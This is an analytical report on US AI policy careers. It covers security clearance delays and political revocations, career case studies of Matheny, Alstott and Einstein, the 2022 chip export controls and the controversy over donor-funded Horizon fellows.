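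Averages that leave out the slowest cases hide the delays that matter most to people with complicated lives. In spring 2026, high-risk investigations averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months, for the investigation alone. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) says that polygraph backlogs and complex cases can make the whole process take six months to a year, or longer.

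The official statistics are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reported significant problems with the data, and the auditors found 63% of the clearance statistics they checked inaccurate or incomplete, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026). The council's main report for spring 2026 puts the number of pending investigations at about 121,000, but the supplement puts it at more than 152,000. By either count the backlog was growing again, and waits may lengthen. In September the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

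Denials are far less documented than delays. The council's quarterly reports cover waiting times, backlogs and returned paperwork but give no denial rate. Harvard Law School says the process "almost always runs smoothly". A low denial rate would be only partly reassuring, because it would leave out applicants who gave up, took another job or lost their job offer before a decision on their clearance.

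### An applicant with foreign friends and past drug use

Suppose a US citizen who studied at Oxford receives a conditional offer from the Pentagon's policy office on 1 February 2027. The job requires a Top Secret clearance. She has several close British friends and one close Chinese friend who does AI research in Beijing. She stopped using marijuana 18 months ago and took MDMA once, four years ago.

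The first column of times below uses the spring 2026 averages for a typical case. The second shows the times if her investigation takes as long as those in the slowest tenth and the adjudicator spends an extra 45 days on written questions.

| Step | Typical applicant | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| SF-86 and fingerprints | 14 days | 21 days |
| Investigation and interview | 67 days | 217 days |
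| Decision | 65 days | 110 days |
| Total | 146 days | 348 days |
| Clearance granted | Late June 2027 | Mid-January 2028 |

Most of the delay comes from the investigation. The applicant's British friends probably add some paperwork, and her years abroad make it harder to confirm where she lived. Looking into her friend in Beijing will probably take longest, because an investigator will want to know how often they talk, what they discuss and whether the friend works for the government. If she doesn't know the friend's employer, she should write that on the form. Walsh and colleagues advise that, in most cases, applicants shouldn't contact people just to fill such gaps.

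Her drug use is a smaller problem if she reports it. She has stopped, and she can sign a statement promising not to start again and accepting that she would lose the clearance if she did. The agency may still refuse to let her begin work early, so she needs a way to support herself for almost a year.

If an applicant omits from her SF-86 that she took MDMA four years ago, investigators may still learn about it from friends or former housemates, even though nobody has a record of it. The adjudicator would then be dealing with a recent lie instead of old drug use. Time and changed habits count in favor of someone who once used drugs, but the main thing that can help someone who lied on the form is having corrected it before being confronted. Knowingly lying on the SF-86 is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

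If an applicant's lie worked, it would leave her permanently vulnerable. A later employer might require a polygraph, and anyone who knew the truth could threaten to reveal it. She could lose her clearance 15 years into a career that depended on it.

Honesty has risks too, as the student in Colorado found. An applicant who expects to be refused for a truthful answer can postpone the application, choose an employer with a shorter waiting period, or take a job that needs no clearance.

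### Costs of holding a clearance

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. DCSA stopped ordering most periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 and now relies on continuous checks of records, such as arrests and debts. Clearance holders must also report certain events to their security office themselves. These rules are in a separate reporting directive listed among the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* policies. Holders normally report private foreign trips, such as a weekend at an AI safety conference in London, and get approval before they go. They also report close new relationships with foreign citizens.

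People with access to compartmented information agree to submit writing related to their work for review before publishing it, for the rest of their lives. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Reviews can take weeks or months, so an article about the latest AI models could be out of date by the time the author is allowed to publish it.

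A clearance also makes it harder to talk to former colleagues. 80,000 Hours advised readers to practice keeping track of where they learned each piece of confidential information and who was allowed to hear it. Someone who reads both classified reports and public research on the same subject has to do this all the time. An official might know from intelligence that a popular claim about Chinese AI is false but be unable to correct it or even hint that it is wrong. Much of the case for having specialists who worry about AI in government is that they can bring in outside expertise. They can still listen to outsiders, but they may be unable to tell them which questions matter most.

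People lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it, but they must keep protecting what they learned for life. Their eligibility traditionally remains valid for two years, during which a new employer can reactivate it without a new investigation. Someone who spends four years at a think tank while the other party is in power will usually need a new one.

### Political revocations since 2025

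Presidents have broad power over clearances, and President Trump has used it against his opponents. On 20 January 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials. Most had signed a 2020 letter saying that the release of emails said to belong to Hunter Biden looked like a Russian operation. In March he withdrew access to classified information from another 15 people, including Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser.

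An order in April revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency who had publicly contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. It also suspended the clearances of employees at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review, though they had done nothing to attract attention. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

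In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence. The New York Times reported that one of them was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency and one of the government's leading experts on AI. Nguyen was a career specialist, the kind of official the advisers had hoped to see in government.

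Trump has also used this power to help his own staff. On his first day back in office, he told the White House counsel to list aides who would immediately receive interim access to Top Secret and compartmented information for up to six months, before their vetting was complete. The guidelines don't cover the president's own staff unless the president decides they should, so for these jobs his support can matter more than a clean record.

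People who lose a clearance this way have limited protection. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer whom Trump had named in March. The government could still act against him for other reasons through its normal procedures. In 2014 GAO recommended changes to how agencies revoke clearances, and its recommendations were still open in 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026).

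For most people the risk is small. Trump and Gabbard named about 100 people in these three rounds, out of some four million clearance holders. But the risk is much greater for people who become prominent, criticize the president or work closely with someone who does. The career advice aimed at senior posts, where some of this is hard to avoid. Former political appointees who work for contractors between administrations are especially vulnerable, because those jobs often require a clearance.

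A clearance is less secure career capital than a degree or technical skill because an official can take it away. But it saves a new employer months of waiting, and some of the most influential jobs in AI policy require one. Someone who can also do useful work with public information has less to lose if their clearance is revoked, and may find it easier to object to a bad decision.

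## What became of people who took these routes

Jason Matheny told effective altruists in 2017 to move between government, universities and nonprofits, and later did so himself. A fellow from Open Philanthropy's first class rose quickly at a federal agency, and former staff of the think tank Matheny founded worked on one of the Biden administration's biggest AI policies. These cases show that the routes could lead to influence, but they are a poor guide to how often that happened, because people who gained little influence rarely appear in press reports or official biographies.

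### Matheny after IARPA

After IARPA, Matheny became the founding director of CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Under President Biden, Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security at the NSC and OSTP (U.S. Congress, *Jason Matheny Biography*, 2023) from March 2021 to June 2022 (Wikipedia, *Jason Gaverick Matheny*).

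Jason Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022. A year later, RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. He was still president in May 2026, when RAND (2026) announced a new head of its national security research. Another RAND division now has centers for AI and security and for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

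In October 2023, Matheny told a RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the next week, the Washington Examiner reported. The executive action was almost certainly Biden's AI order, which President Trump later revoked. Matheny was describing his organization's work to his own staff, and "informed" could mean that RAND supplied anything from a central idea to a minor detail. But if he was even partly right, RAND influenced two major AI policies within 16 months of his leaving the White House.

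Matheny's success is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare. He was already IARPA's director when he gave the advice, and few of his listeners could expect to start a think tank with $55 million, as he did.

Jeff Alstott is a better example of someone moving up from a program manager's job. He was running IARPA's TrojAI program in 2020, then worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny before moving to RAND. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. That September he testified to a Senate panel about the dangers of AI, especially in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

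Congress did not adopt Alstott's licensing plan, so his record is better evidence of access than of results. His career also fits the advice to find a rising official and become useful to them. But Matheny's success may have helped cause Alstott's, so their careers can't count as separate tests of the routes.

### Einstein's two and a half years at CISA

Lisa Einstein started at a much lower level. She was one of the three fellows in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class who went to the executive branch, and she joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and services such as power and water. That year she became executive director of CISA's outside advisory committee. She became the agency's senior adviser for AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in August 2024.

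She went from fellow to CISA's top AI job in about two years, far faster than people usually rise through the civil service. Her credentials were unusually strong. According to Open Philanthropy, she had studied for two master's degrees at Stanford, in computer science and international policy, and had led a research team for H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump. She might have found another way into the agency with that background. The fellowship probably helped most by placing her at CISA a few months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which agencies suddenly needed people who understood AI.

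She held the top job only briefly. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) reported that she resigned in February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass layoffs. CISA still classified her as probationary, even though she had worked there since 2022. She turned down the government's deferred resignation offer and, according to a person familiar with the matter, left voluntarily. CISA had been about to hire roughly five more people for her team, but the layoffs and a hiring freeze prevented the hires.

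Einstein had held the post for about six months. Her publicly stated job was to help CISA use AI for cyber defense and to protect critical systems from misuse of AI. This was useful work, but the advisers worried mainly about far more capable future systems. According to the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*, she has since advised research at a Stanford laboratory.

Her career supports the claim that a fellowship can shorten the wait for a senior post. It also shows that little of a person's work may last if they leave before building a team. A successor can keep using the procedures she wrote, but CISA never hired the five specialists who could have continued her work.

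### The October 2022 chip controls

The largest policy linked to this network is the set of export controls that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train the most capable AI models.

CSET researchers had studied China's dependence on foreign chips well before the rule. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) set out the security benefits of that dependence for the United States and its allies. A later CSET report found that the Chinese military relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. Another CSET researcher, Emily Weinstein, proposed a new export control regime in testimony to a congressional commission.

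Some of CSET's staff then moved into government. Saif Khan, who wrote the 2021 brief, joined the NSC staff under Biden, as did Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET. Matheny was already working on technology policy at the White House.

The government began with a narrower step. In early September 2022 it emerged that officials had blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.) The October rule went much further. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a sequence of restrictions intended to close off each way around the last:

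- China could not buy the most advanced AI chips.
- It could not buy the software and machinery needed to design and make such chips itself.
- It could not buy the critical components needed to build that machinery.

According to *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022), the rule also barred American citizens and green card holders from supporting certain chip work in China without permission, and companies had to suspend some of their activities there immediately.

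The best evidence that CSET's alumni mattered is about Chhabra. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a WIRED report, several former officials called his determination and skill in working the bureaucracy central to making the chip strategy happen. WIRED noted that scholars with bold ideas often join governments but seldom see those ideas become policy so quickly; Khan's brief came out only 21 months before the rule.

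It is much harder to show that the rule would have been different without them. Ambrose named Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls, and Sullivan had far more authority than anyone who came from CSET. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, so the general idea was not new. Matheny left the White House more than three months before the announcement. He may have helped prepare the policy, but his job title alone doesn't prove that he did.

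CSET seems to have given officials a detailed account of where China was vulnerable, and to have had alumni in a position to use it. Sullivan might have wanted tough controls anyway, but without people who knew the supply chain, he might have got slower or cruder ones, perhaps blocking chips but leaving China free to buy the machines that make them. The career advisers hoped for this kind of influence, which took a well-funded think tank and a sympathetic president as well as a few capable recruits.

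### Safer or more dangerous rivalry

People disagree about whether this influence did any good. Flynn trusted only a few recommendations, and one of them was to avoid arms races. The chip controls can be seen either as a way to slow a dangerous rival or as a move in such a race.

Supporters of the controls first cite the military uses of AI. Chhabra told WIRED that American technology should not help adversaries build AI that they would use against American troops. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says that the chips used for advanced language models also help modernize China's armed forces, whose strategists expect AI to speed up target selection. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always more about AI than chips. By its figures, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialized processors, and a model in 2030 could need millions.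 If that is right, a shortage of chips will hurt China more as models grow.

Critics doubt the shortage will last. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* warned that the controls would confirm Beijing's belief that the United States wants to contain China, and would probably lead Beijing to invest even more in making its own chips. Near the end of Biden's term, Gina Raimondo, whose department issued the controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps.

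The critics have some historical support. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the chip controls with CoCom, the Cold War system the United States and its allies used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to violate the restrictions, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The chip controls have also grown. The United States acted alone in October 2022 while it was still negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chip machinery, and it tightened the rules a year later to close loopholes.

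The controls also affect much more than weapons. In *'An Act of War'* (Palmer 2023), the former trade official Emily Kilcrease pointed out that the technologies in which the United States had decided China should not advance would also power future economic growth. The chip analyst C.J. Muse told Palmer that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. The controls hurt American firms too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* predicts that they will cripple American makers of chip machinery, and cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs at home.

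Whether slowing China reduces the risk from advanced AI depends largely on what the American companies do with a lead. It could help if they use the extra time to test their models and fix problems. If they race each other just as hard, the controls add little safety and may make an agreement with China more difficult. Supporters can reply that China is more likely to negotiate when it is behind. The sources on both sides are mostly about Chinese capabilities and American profits, so they do little to settle this question.

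By 2026 the bipartisan consensus behind the controls had broken down. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* describes a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. In August 2025, for example, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who said American firms were not short of high-end chips. The officials who designed the 2022 rule could not secure lasting support for it, and several have left government. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which has its own interest in how Washington treats Chinese competitors.

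### Success stories from the 2022 speaker series

*US Policy Careers Speaker Series* (Meissner and Baker, 2022) announced a summer 2022 series of talks on policy careers for effective altruists. About a dozen professionals spoke. One of the organizers summarized the talks in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, without naming the speakers, and ended up much more optimistic than 80,000 Hours, which expected most entrants to have little effect.

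Some of the claimed effects were large. One speaker had "very plausibly" secured billions of dollars in government spending for an important cause within a few months, and another argued that they might have swung a very influential election. Of the two executive-branch officials who discussed their impact, one had been in government for several years and counted about six moments that would each have easily justified the career. The other had been there less than a year and didn't think they had had much direct effect yet.

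The less successful official may be more typical, or may have needed more time. The speakers broadly agreed that most of a policy professional's work makes little or no difference, because someone else would have done much the same. They thought nearly all the good came from a few opportunities, which people had to set aside time to look for. One speaker thought a person who merely survives in government does far less good than one who thrives there. On that view, the high average success of very well-suited people is compatible with 80,000 Hours' more pessimistic prediction for everyone.

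The summary warned of strong "selection and attention effects": organizers were more likely to hear from, hear about and remember people with unusually successful careers. For example, suppose 100 people enter government and ten have a major success. If organizers invite half of those ten and 5% of the other 90, they would get an average of 5 speakers from the first group and 4.5 from the second. Just over half of the speakers would have had a major success, compared with a tenth of all entrants.

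The author thought the warning applied less to the successes involving the billions and the election, because the organizers had not known about them when they invited the speakers. This removes one source of bias, but the organizers still chose people whose careers looked worth hearing about, and such people are also more likely to have successes the organizers don't know about. The speakers also judged their own impact. According to a footnote, some of the official's six successes had not yet paid off, and it was hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

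### What a fair test would need

A fair test of a route would start with a list of everyone who took it, made before anyone knew how they would do. Open Philanthropy published the names and placements of all 15 fellows in its 2022 class, which makes that class a good candidate. A researcher could follow each fellow for ten years, including those who left policy, and record the posts they held and the decisions they affected.

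The programs' own figures don't show how much difference the programs made. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, says that 100% of fellows who completed Horizon's program stayed in policy or public service. That figure excludes anyone who dropped out and doesn't measure whether those who stayed influenced any decisions. Horizon's 2025 review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, says its programs enabled more than 150 professionals to move into technology policy over three years. Some of them would presumably have moved anyway.

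To find out how many, the researcher would need a comparison group of similar people who did not get the fellowship. The best group would come from a lottery among equally qualified finalists. Applicants who narrowly missed selection would be a reasonable substitute, though the selectors may have spotted real differences between them and the people they chose.

Fifteen fellows would still be too few to measure the fellowship's effect. If the fellowship doubled a person's chance of reaching a senior post within a decade, from 10% to 20%, a researcher with 15 people in each group would expect three fellows and one or two people in the comparison group to reach one. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance would require about 200 people in each group. Horizon's programs combined might supply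 enough fellows within a few more years, if Horizon published complete records.

Even this would measure what a fellowship does for the fellow's career, not what the fellow does for the government. An office that doesn't get a fellow usually finds someone else, so a researcher would have to compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one and went without. Outside experts would then have to judge the offices' decisions without knowing which offices had fellows, and count harmful decisions as well as good ones. They might disagree about whether a policy like the chip controls was good or harmful.

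### Donor-funded staff and their critics

In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

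One of the critics' two main objections was about priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a fixation on speculative dangers would lead to the wrong policies and distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation, so focusing on the wrong problems would be a big mistake.

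The other was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy program officer, sat on Anthropic's board. Raji feared that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

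Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it funded many people who did not share its concerns and that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that AAAS and others also fund fellows in Congress. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff.

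The reply about money is fairly convincing. Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use licensing to enrich the company. The reply about screening is weaker. In a document updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. A donor that selects people for their interest in a subject will tend to get people who think it is important, even if the donor never tells them what to recommend.

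Alstott had made matters worse by asking recipients to keep his licensing proposal, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the document was not final, and that funders could not influence RAND's conclusions. Even so, an open draft would have better served officials who want the public to trust a policy.

Neither critics nor the programs had much reason to play down the fellows' influence, since critics were presenting it as a cause for worry and the programs needed to convince donors that they were getting results. In some known cases the influence was modest. The Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act before the committee hired the fellow full-time, and Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy.

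In 2025 the criticism spread to the political right. The Washington Examiner pointed to two Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both later received offers to stay in government. The Examiner also noted that Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing his chip bill, though his office would not say whether the fellow had helped with it. A person close to Horizon said the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats.

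That did not protect the wider movement. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". The complaint had almost reversed since 2023, when Raji feared that the network would help the big AI companies by getting them regulated on favorable terms. The Trump administration objected that the network wanted to regulate them at all.

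The movement is an easy target for a Republican administration because most of its members lean left; Forlini reports that 70% did in a 2024 survey. The attacks may not have changed many minds about AI itself, since a recent Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But federal managers are more likely than the public to act on what Hegseth and Michael say. Michael oversees the CDAO, and an applicant there who once took a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy may now have to explain it to people who report to him.
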